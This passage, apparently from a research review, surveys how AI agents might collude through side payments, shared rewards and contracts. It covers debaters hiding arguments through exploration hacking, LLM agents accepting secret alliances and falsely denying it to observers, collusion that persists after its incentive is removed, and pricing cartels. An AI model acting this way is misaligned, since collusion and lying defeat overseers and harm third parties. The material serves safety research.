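If both debaters stay silent, either can earn more by breaking the silence, getting 0.7 instead of 0.5 in the example without a bet. Training should therefore reinforce that move as soon as a debater tries it, but this argument depends on debaters being willing to try it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It addresses exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it does not want humans to know about it. If a debater challenges a flaw only once in a million debates, a training run of 10,000 debates has about a 1% chance of ever producing the higher reward for that challenge.

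Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts at the same task and see how much better its best attempt does. They admit that they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap in their argument. The first test is also weak against a pact of silence, because a Bob who is part of the pact may go on avoiding the winning argument during the extra training, so a separately trained critic would be a better check.

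With a real side bet, the result of the test also depends on which payoff it measures. When the winner pays the loser 0.4, a debater that breaks the silence gets 0.46 after the payment instead of 0.5, so a test that measures this payoff would find nothing. The debater's official reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 before the cost of the bet, and only a test that measures this reward would reveal what the judge is missing. A training program counts only the official reward, so it discourages the bet whatever the debaters have promised each other. A deployed agent that can spend and receive money faces no such pressure unless its developer keeps training it, as Buhl and colleagues propose to do throughout deployment.

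## What happens when artificial agents can pay one another?

In training, a program assigns the reward, and the agents' promises to each other don't change it. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study learning agents whose payments to each other do count toward their reward. Their main example is online advertising, where automated bidders compete in enormous numbers of auctions on behalf of advertisers. They ask what happens if the advertisers let these bidders pay each other, so that each bidder learns from its auction profit plus what it receives from rivals, minus what it pays them.

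In the first stage of the model, each user chooses a payment policy for their agent, a rule that sets how much the agent will pay each of the others after every possible combination of actions. In the second stage, the agents play the same game repeatedly with those policies fixed. Each agent is a no-regret learner, an algorithm that in the long run does about as well as the best single fixed action would have done. The users care only about their long-run average payoff, so losses while the agents are still learning don't matter.

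A payment policy can depend on the outcome, so the model allows side bets. But in the auction results, agents pay a rival for bidding low, which is a side payment for an action rather than a side bet.

### Paying a rival to bid zero

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at 100 and Bob at 80. If their agents bid these amounts, Alice wins, pays 80 and gains 20.

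Now Alice gives her agent a payment policy. If it bids exactly 100 and Bob's agent bids zero, it pays Bob's agent 1. If it bids anything other than 100, it pays Bob's agent 1,000. Alice is using the larger payment to threaten her own agent, which soon learns always to bid 100 and then never has to pay the 1,000. Bob's agent can now win only by paying at least 100 for something worth 80 to Bob. Losing bids earn nothing in the auction, but a bid of zero earns 1 from Alice, so Bob's agent learns to bid zero. Alice gets the item for nothing and gains 99 after paying Bob.

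Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works with any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. Bob cannot profitably counter with his own payments, because he would have to compensate Alice's agent for the 1,000 it loses by bidding differently. Alice could gain slightly by paying Bob even less, but this gain can be made arbitrarily small, so the policies are very nearly an equilibrium. The seller's average revenue falls to zero in the long run, though the payments don't cause all of that fall. Earlier work found that no-regret bidders in these auctions tend to settle on prices below 80 even without payments.

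In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so Alice would gain nothing by committing to bid her full value. Suppose she now values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0.5. Without payments between the agents, Alice's agent learns to bid about 0.5, just enough to keep Bob's agent from outbidding it. Alice gains 0.5, Bob gains nothing and the seller receives 0.5.

Alice can do better by paying Bob's agent 0.25 whenever it bids zero. Bob's agent will then never bid more than 0.25, because winning at a higher price would earn it less than the payment, so Alice's agent has no reason to bid more than 0.25 either. If both always bid zero, with ties going to Alice, Bob's agent could win with a tiny bid and gain almost 0.5 instead of the 0.25 payment. In equilibrium, both agents therefore vary their bids. Alice's agent bids zero half the time and Bob's three quarters of the time, and their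 other bids range up to 0.25.

A bid of 0.25 always wins for Alice and leaves her 0.75, and the other bids her agent uses must do equally well on average. She pays Bob 0.25 in three quarters of the auctions, or 0.1875 on average, so she keeps 0.5625. Bob gets 0.25 from bidding zero, and his agent's other bids must do equally well.

| Average per auction | No payments | Alice pays 0.25 for a bid of zero |
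|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.5 | about 0.10 |
| Lost when Bob wins | 0 | about 0.09 |

The result in the last row occurs because Bob now wins about 18% of the auctions, although the item is worth only half as much to him. Most of what the seller loses goes to Bob, and Alice gains only 0.0625. If she pays *η* for each bid of zero, her payoff is (0.5 + *η*)(1 − *η*), which reaches its maximum of 0.5625 when *η* is 0.25. Paying either 0.1 or 0.4 would leave her with 0.54.

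Kolumbus and colleagues also simulated 100,000 first-price auctions between learning agents with these values, and the bids closely matched the theory. Economists already knew that, even without payments between bidders, first-price auctions have low-revenue outcomes in which no bidder regrets its play. Kolumbus and colleagues know of no natural learning process that reaches those outcomes, but payments give the agents a way to reach similar ones.

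The first-price result requires that the agents use a common type of learning algorithm, which rarely chooses an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. With two bidders, every equilibrium in payment policies makes both users better off and the seller worse off. With more than two, the proof shows only that someone has a reason to start paying.

### Games other than auctions

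Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user wants to be the first to pay. They find that many games are unstable. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two learning agents end up defecting and get 1/3 each. If one user offers the other's agent slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, that agent learns to cooperate while the first user's agent goes on defecting. The user who pays gets almost 5/3, and the other gets slightly more than 1/3. As in Jackson and Wilkie's model, each player would rather pay the other to cooperate while defecting itself.

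With two players, no equilibrium in payment policies leaves either user worse off than a game without payments would. A user who was worse off could return every payment it received and make no others, which would restore the original game. With three players this defence can fail, because two may make a deal that harms the third, who has no payment to return.

The theorem also implies that payments between two learning agents bring no gain in a zero-sum contest, where one user can do better only if the other does worse. Such payments benefit bidders in an auction because the bidders can take money from the seller, whose payoff isn't part of their game.

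The auction results also assume that each user knows what the item is worth to the others and can commit to one policy for a long time. Whatever carries out the payments must have access to the losing bids. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how users would reach an equilibrium, though they argue that even a user who only looks for small improvements would start to pay.

Trading programs on blockchains already make related payments. They offer money to have particular currency transactions carried out first, so that they can profit from price differences and sometimes manipulate prices. Kolumbus and colleagues describe these payments as widespread and largely unregulated, and note that some of the strategies would be illegal in traditional markets. However, the programs are paying for an earlier place in the queue rather than paying an opponent to lose.

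### Owning a share of an opponent's reward

A payment policy has to put a price on every relevant action, which is a lot of work in a complicated game. A reward share is simpler, because one agent just receives a fixed fraction of whatever another earns. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyse agents that each keep a fraction *s* of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others. (In the opening example of the debate, *s* was the fraction given away. Here it is the fraction kept.)

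If two agents earn A and B, the first ends up with

*s*A + (1 − *s*)B = (A + B)/2 + (2*s* − 1)(A − B)/2.

Kalai and Kalai's decomposition splits the agents' rewards into a shared part and a rival part. If two agents each keep a share *s* of their own reward and give the rest to the other, the shared part is unchanged and the rival part is multiplied by 2*s* − 1, so no rivalry remains when each keeps half. In a debate over a single prize, exchanging equal shares has the same effect as a side bet in which the winner pays the loser. But if the shares also cover later rewards, the agents don't have to negotiate a new bet before every contest.

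In games where the players share some interests, a smaller exchange may be enough to change what the agents do. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

| The other agent | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Cooperating is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
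| Cooperates | 2 | 3*s* | *s* ≤ 2/3 |
| Defects | 3(1 − *s*) | 1 | *s* ≤ 2/3 |

Agents that keep less than two thirds of their reward therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other to cooperate, and they don't need to meet again. They do need a binding agreement to hand over the rewards and a currency that both value equally.

Willis and colleagues define a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest fraction of their rewards that agents can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. When this level is high, exchanging a small share of rewards is enough to give agents that reason. The level is 3/4 in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. For *n* players it can be as low as 1/*n*, so in the worst case ten agents would each have to give away nine tenths of what they earn.

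Players in larger groups can sometimes keep more of their payoffs by choosing whom to share with. Suppose each of three players either defects and gets 1, or cooperates and gives the others a total of 3. If the 3 is split between the other two, each player must share with both of them and can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff without making defection the better choice. If all of it goes to the next player in a circle, each player needs to share only with the one who can help it, and can keep 3/4. A player who cooperates then gets back a quarter of the 3 it gave, which equals the three quarters of 1 it would keep by defecting.

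These calculations show what rational agents would do once they had exchanged shares. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents would learn to make the exchange. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma above, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Two cooperators therefore got a total of −2, and two defectors got a total of −4.

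Without reward sharing, the agents learned to defect. When the program always gave each agent half of their combined reward, they learned to cooperate. In a third version, each agent chose in every round whether to share, and the program split the rewards only if both agreed. The agents went back to defecting, because an agent did best by defecting and refusing to share.

In the fourth version, the agents could trade half of their rewards at a time. Each trade required both agents' consent and stayed in place until both agreed to another. The agents drifted towards defection at first but eventually learned to cooperate. The trades worked like a binding contract, because an agent could no longer take back its share in the same round in which it defected. This probably explains the difference from the third version.

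When the agents could trade a tenth at a time, they again learned to cooperate, and holdings of about 40% of their own reward and 60% of the other's seemed to work well. That is more sharing than the dilemma requires. With these holdings in a zero-sum game, 2*s* − 1 would be −0.2, so each agent would gain by losing.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a game in which two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a distant river clean. Without reward shares, neither agent had a reason to clean. Before each episode, each agent named the fraction of its reward it wanted to keep, and the higher figure applied to both, so either could veto sharing. The agents learned to divide the work, one cleaning the river while the other picked apples, although it was unclear whether their total reward had stabilised.

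These experiments resemble side bets more than the auction results do, because the value of a reward share depends on the outcome. But the games were dilemmas in which both agents could gain, not contests decided by a judge. The program that calculated the rewards also carried out the trades, so the agents were trained on rewards that included every transfer. Debaters in an ordinary training run have no program that carries out trades between them.

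### Language models that write contracts

Small networks can learn to use a market designed for them, but language models can write the deal themselves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play one another in every combination.

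The models played four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player can give money to another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pool that benefits all three.

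In the contract version of each game, every player first proposed a contract specifying payments between players for particular actions. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player could accept or reject the winning contract before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the earlier contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 would be enough to sustain cooperation. Since the contract needs everyone's acceptance, no player can undo it with a separate promise, as players could in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

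Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that players get 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. They also simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually became more common.

| Version of the game | Average score | Score after the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| No way to make deals | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
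| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These scores measure payoffs, not how often the models cooperated. Without a way to make deals, the newer models defected in nearly every game, and only GPT-4o regularly cooperated. With contracts, the players recovered 80% of what they could gain by cooperating.

Some models did better with the contracts than others. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, so it must have gained at other players' expense. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" to players that defected. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Success rates were lower in the trust game, at 83% for Claude and 50% to 67% for the other models.

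One good proposal was often enough because the models could recognise it when they voted. Except in the trust game, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases. A group of agents may therefore be able to make a side deal that most of its members could not have designed.

The contracts in CoopEval paid for actions rather than for winning, and the experiment enforced them automatically. CoopEval therefore shows that models can agree on useful payments, but not that they would keep a deal that nobody enforces. The models in Wyse and colleagues' experiment often failed to keep such deals.

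### Offers of payment in realistic stories

The CoopEval games describe little more than the actions and points. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts similar choices into 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one story, two AI companies must each choose between enforcing strict safeguards against misuse and quietly loosening them to win customers. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which loosening the safeguards counts as defecting.

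Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of the stories. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time, far more than most of the CoopEval models did without contracts. The difference seems to come largely from the stories. When Cobben and colleagues showed the models only the payoffs, both sides defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

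They then tested five ways of improving the outcomes, using six of the models. To represent side payments, they added to the story that the other party would pay substantial compensation if the model took a particular action, enough to make that action more profitable than any alternative. They specified no amount, and no money changed hands. The other four additions described a message from the other party, a contract binding that party, a contract with penalties for both sides, and advice from a mediator.

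Before these additions, the six models reached the best combined outcome 62% of the time and a Nash equilibrium of the original game 44% of the time. All five additions made the best outcome more common, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for the contract binding the other party to 31 for the mediator. Offers of payment fell between the two. They also lowered the share of equilibrium outcomes from 44% to 39%, as one would expect if the offers led some models to give up an action that the original payoffs favoured.

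However, it is hard to tell whether the models were responding to the money. Every offer of payment also showed the model which action somebody wanted it to take. The mediator's advice did the same without payment and had the largest effect, so the models may have just been following suggestions. A better test would offer real points in varying amounts and check whether larger offers changed more choices.

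### When a useful skill harms the principal

CoopEval and GT-HarmBench both count a higher combined payoff for the players as a success. That works in the story about the two AI companies, because strict safeguards also protect the public. But a company could just as easily accept payment to loosen its safeguards as to enforce them.

The same reasoning applies to debaters. In an earlier example, a debater no longer gained by exposing a flaw once the winner had to give away a third of the prize. Two thirds is also the most that players in the prisoner's dilemma can keep of their own rewards and still have reason to cooperate, so an exchange of rewards that gets them to cooperate would also keep these two debaters quiet about the flaw.

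To make such a deal, the debaters would have to find terms that benefit both of them, recognise a good proposal and see that their best action has changed. The models in CoopEval could often do all of this. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when agents disregard the interests of others, and they give collusion as an example.

Their experiment doesn't show that models would use these skills against a principal. Nobody outside the games lost anything when the players cooperated, so a model had no reason to object to a contract on a third party's behalf. GT-HarmBench's results suggest that models consider more than payoffs when a story describes the wider consequences. A debater might therefore turn down a contract that plainly described cheating the judge, but it would have less reason to hesitate over one that presented the payment as a way for both sides to reduce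 their risk.

### Payments inside a coalition

Some principals design payments between agents into their systems. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) use them to organise a population of language-model agents without a central manager. The agents all run on the same model but have different prompts. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act, and keeps any reward its action earns.

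An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. Each agent also pays a regular rent. If an agent's wealth falls below zero, the system replaces it. The wealthiest agents produce modified copies of themselves.

This arrangement can serve the principal well. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of weak agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without their restrictions. The average across runs was 43.9%. On financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auctions.

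The bankruptcy rule is supposed to remove agents that contribute nothing, but a coalition can use the payment rule to get around it. Suppose an outsider, Carol, does some useful work. Alice then bids 3 to take over and does nothing useful. Bob bids 5 to take over from her and finishes the task for a reward of 10.

| | Pays | Receives | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 to Carol | 5 from Bob | 2 |
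| Bob | 5 to Alice | 10 from the task | 5 |
| Alice and Bob together | 3 to Carol | 10 from the task | 7 |

Bob's payment to Alice doesn't change their combined wealth. If he bid 8 instead of 5, she would gain 5 and he would gain 2, but the total would still be 7. If Alice had stayed out, Bob would have paid his 5 to Carol, and Alice and Bob together would have gained only 5. By taking a turn, Alice gets the 2 that Carol would otherwise have earned.

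A rule that removes agents based on their individual wealth would remove neither Alice nor Bob, because both are profitable. If Bob bid only 2, Alice would lose 1 every time and eventually go bankrupt, so she survives only because he bids more. The coalition can last as long as its income from tasks and outsiders covers its rent and its payments to outsiders, but it could not survive on payments between its members alone.

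This shows that the rule allows a cartel, but not that one would form. The system sets each agent's bid when the agent joins and never changes it, so Bob could not decide to pay Alice more. But each agent decides when to enter an auction, and the cartel only requires Bob to stay out until Alice has had her turn.

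## Do language-model agents collude when no payments are offered?

Most experiments on collusion between language models give the models no way to pay each other. These experiments test whether models are willing and able to collude, so they are not evidence about side bets. But two opponents can make a side bet only if both are willing to join a private deal at someone else's expense. Zeng and Rudzicz measured that willingness separately from what the models did once they had a deal.

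### Accepting a secret ally

The experiments used two games with four players each. In Liar's Bar, the bluffing game mentioned earlier, players take turns putting down one to three cards and claiming that they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. The loser of a challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Players score points for surviving and for judging claims correctly. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. They can also "zap" a neighbour, who then cannot move for five steps.

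Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player a secret tool to share with a partner, either a private message channel or strategic hints that the other players would not see. In the standard offer, they told the player that the tool was "unfair to other players". If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if that partner accepted a separate invitation. Neither player lost anything by refusing.

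Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Because each alliance needed two willing partners, a model that refused could also stop others from forming one. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. A side bet between opponents also needs both to agree, though two copies of one model would probably give the same answer.

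Both models that had refused the tools began accepting them when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally. The neutral offer of the channel still made clear that it was private and that the other players did not know about it, but left out the word "unfair" and any mention of fighting or eliminating anyone. Four newer models responded to the wording in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted.

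| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Wording could also make models more cautious. When the offer listed ethical objections to the tool, none of the eight larger models in the original group accepted more than 16% of the time. The two refusers also did not accept every offer that sounded neutral. They accepted at most 37% of the time when Zeng and Rudzicz used similar wording to offer them analysis and guidance tools that were open to every player.

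Their refusals therefore seem to have depended more on how the offer described the tool than on what the tool did. Such refusals are a poor safeguard against side bets, because an agent proposing one has no reason to call it unfair.

The models were instructed to maximise their survival and points, so some may have accepted only because they were following orders. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction but kept the scoring rules, the eight models they ran on their own computers accepted or refused exactly as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted everything. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel but accepted the hints only 14% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hints. The instruction therefore explains much of the acceptance in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but almost none in the other models.

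In some trials, Zeng and Rudzicz also told the newer models that an outside evaluator could inspect their decision. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still accepted every neutral offer. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both tools whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see the decision.

Models that had accepted a tool then had to report whether they had accepted it. When the observer could check the record, the models nearly always told the truth. When the observer could see only the model's own report, Sonnet 5 denied every acceptance of a secret tool, the two OpenAI models denied some, and Opus 5 denied none. In 65 of the 72 false denials, the model kept the tool. Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools too, so it may have been reacting to the observer more than hiding collusion. The OpenAI models lied only about the secret tools.

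### What the allies did

When two players of Liar's Bar had a private channel, they challenged 30.7% of claims, down from 97.6% without one. They bluffed only slightly more often, so most of their gain came from bluffs that nobody exposed. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner, and about 80% revealed the sender's cards. These explicit agreements resemble a pact of silence between debaters. A player earns 2 points for catching a bluff, so each ally gave up points by staying quiet and received the same protection in return.

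In Cleanup, the alliance mainly hurt the other players. With the private channel, their average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32 per game, while the allies' average fell from 6.79 to 5.87, a difference that could be due to chance. The payoff-based definition of collusion given earlier requires the allies to gain, and on these averages they did not. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the case still qualifies because the allies' cumulative scores ended higher than in games without a tool.

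These results are weaker evidence of the models' own inclinations than the acceptance rates are, because the models did not have to invent the pact. The invitation asked the partner to commit to never challenging its ally and claimed that the alliance would ensure that its "source code survives". The strategic hints repeated the advice about challenges in every round. Zeng and Rudzicz also ran the games with only four small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the study does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would play with a secret ally.

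### Waiving a rule together

An operator who discovers collusion might remove the incentive or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* tests whether such remedies work, using a task Shi, Zhang and Yang designed for *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). *Sticky Collusion* reports that the earlier study found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs began with an explicit agreement in their chat, while in others one agent privately decided to relax the rule.

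In the task, two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs and then judge the other's work. They may accept it only if they have seen the complete log of the other's check. But a log is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict, and accepting usually earns the points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

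Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For each of three models, the study saved the histories of 15 rewarded pairs once they had accepted each other's work twice. It then resumed each history several times, with one thing changed. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
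| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty seems only to have cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so a larger penalty might have worked better. The audit message, which named the violation, had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna and much less effect on the other models.

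How the collusion had started made little difference to whether it continued after the reward stopped. Nine of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement, such as a Gemini agent's proposal "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". GPT-6-Luna agents made no explicit agreements. The pairs with an agreement kept colluding in every episode, and so did nearly all the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs without one.

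Replacing one agent ended the mutual acceptance because the newcomer followed the rule. The agent that stayed kept breaking it, accepting 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomer's work in the three models. It seems to have learned that a summary was good enough, rather than to have made a bargain, since an agent in a bargain would normally stop returning favours it no longer received. In GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it accepted less often than it had with its old partner, so the partner's behaviour had some influence.

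When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run, whether or not an experienced agent was present. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

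Collusion persisted through the agents' memory, and deleting only part of that memory usually did not end it. Removing past chat ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. A pair might therefore keep colluding if an operator cleared their messages but kept their notes.

Fixing the cause worked immediately. When the study lifted the message limit, so that agents could send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty, Alice accepted it in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about the same as agents with no history. The agents were evidently still judging the quality of the work. Their principal had given them a rule they could not satisfy and rewarded them for ignoring it, so accepting a plausible summary was a reasonable response. It is a stretch to call this collusion, especially where the agents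 never agreed on anything. Its persistence is still a concern, because two agents that had learned to overlook each other's errors for a good reason might continue after that reason was gone.

### Sellers with a chat channel

Auctions give a clearer example of explicit agreement at someone else's expense. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three language-model buyers and three language-model sellers traded in eight-round sealed-bid auctions. Each agent's goal was to maximise its profit. The agents could choose to message one another, and the prompts did not suggest a use for the messages.

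Sellers used it to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning. Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid," and GPT-4o proposed that it would win one round and its rival the next. A seller that accepts such a plan gives up a sale now in return for one later, much as the sumo wrestlers repaid a win with a loss. Nobody had given the agents a means of payment, but this trade is a side payment in kind rather than a side bet.

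A separate model, o3, used the logs to score the illegality of each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These scores measure what the agents wrote, and the study reports no auctions without messages for comparison, so the scores don't show how much the agreements raised prices. When sellers could not write to each other, some made arrangements with a buyer instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with one buyer on the exact bids that would produce a sale at 52. This avoids competition in a sealed-bid auction, though it would be ordinary bargaining in most other markets.

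Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran 20 sessions and let the sellers message one another in half of them. Five sellers valued one lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. With messages, the sellers' written reasoning showed more attempts at coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and drew closer together. Without messages, their reasoning still showed some interest in coordinating, but their asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

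The sellers agreed on high prices, but this did not raise their profits. Their average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but their total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without, which implies that they sold less. Both differences are small compared with the variation between sessions.

Pressure from management had a stronger effect. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the seller's chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, the average sale price rose to $96.26. A warning alone that a regulator was reading their messages lowered it to $86.24, but with both messages it was $96.16. The executive's message also told each seller that management was tracking its average sale price. Even a seller acting alone would therefore have had good reason to hold out for more, so the higher price is weak evidence of collusion.

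### Prices that rise without an agreement

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests two pricing agents that could not communicate. Each set the price of a product that cost $1 to make, and after every round it saw its rival's price and its own sales and profit. If each maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.93. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model, starting near the competitive price, averaged $1.67 over 300 rounds and captured 44% of the extra profit a monopolist could make.

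GPT-5.4 averaged $1.55 and captured about 20%. When its prompt told it to avoid collusion, its price fell to $1.47, the competitive level. Given the same instruction, the small model raised its price to $1.90 and its profit fell, so it apparently misunderstood. An instruction may not always be enough even for a capable model. *Sticky Collusion* cites an experiment with firms that chose quantities, where a rule in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked.

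The number and type of sellers also affect prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22% with two patient language-model sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When language models competed with older pricing programs that learn by trial and error, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

The sellers in these markets made no agreement, so the high prices could be tacit collusion or simply poor pricing. The difference depends on how a seller would respond if its rival cut its price. The sellers are colluding if each keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. If each would charge the same price whatever the other did, the high prices are poor pricing, because either seller could undercut its rival and keep the profit.

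In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test whether sellers punish a rival for cutting its price. They copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the other might retaliate by also dropping to 1.63, or ignore the cut and stay at 1.81. Even a seller that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, because a cheaper rival takes some of its customers. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the seller that made the cut does not gain from it.

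Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched price cuts almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. The other models mostly followed fixed rules. Multiplying all the money amounts by ten should not affect a strategic seller's relative markup, but it moved Qwen3-8B from pricing far above the monopoly level to pricing almost exactly at it. Most agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one.

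*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues instead that GPT-4 firms deliberately held back output when choosing how much to produce. Its evidence is that the firms' investment decisions showed they could find the most profitable option. But an agent can optimise well in one decision and use a rule of thumb in another. It would be better evidence to force one firm to cheat by raising its output and see how its rivals respond.

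Buyers pay the same high price whether agents collude or each misjudges the market, but blocking messages or replacing a partner will not help in the second case. Because the price is the same, market experiments are hard to interpret. *Sticky Collusion* also includes pilot tests in two simulated markets, which failed because new agents did not compete to begin with, so persistent collusion looked the same as the agents' default behavior.

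Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive price and ignored its rival. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts against a rival that kept undercutting it. After either of these last two kinds of training, two copies of the agent earned nearly full cartel profits when paired with each other. But only agents trained against the undercutting rival learned to respond to a cut, and their responses made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

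The language models hardly ever tried the longer price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, so none of them learned it. This is mildly reassuring about debaters trained against copies of themselves, because a pact of silence backed by retaliation would require each debater to discover how to punish a partner that broke it. Debaters could still fall silent without learning to punish anyone if arguing reduced their payoff, as in the earlier examples.

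### Prompts, role-play and small models

Innocuous phrases in a prompt affected how much models colluded, according to *Sticky Collusion*. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two prompts with phrases of this kind, from an influential GPT-4 pricing experiment that later studies copied. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a competitor could increase sales.

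That objection is strong against the games in Liar's Bar, where the pact was written into the prompts, but weaker against the auctions and pricing games, because real businesses will certainly tell their agents to protect profits. The auction prompts did encourage collusion in a subtler way, though. They described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and included a statement that another system handled risk checks, which might lead a model to assume that it wasn't responsible for following the law.

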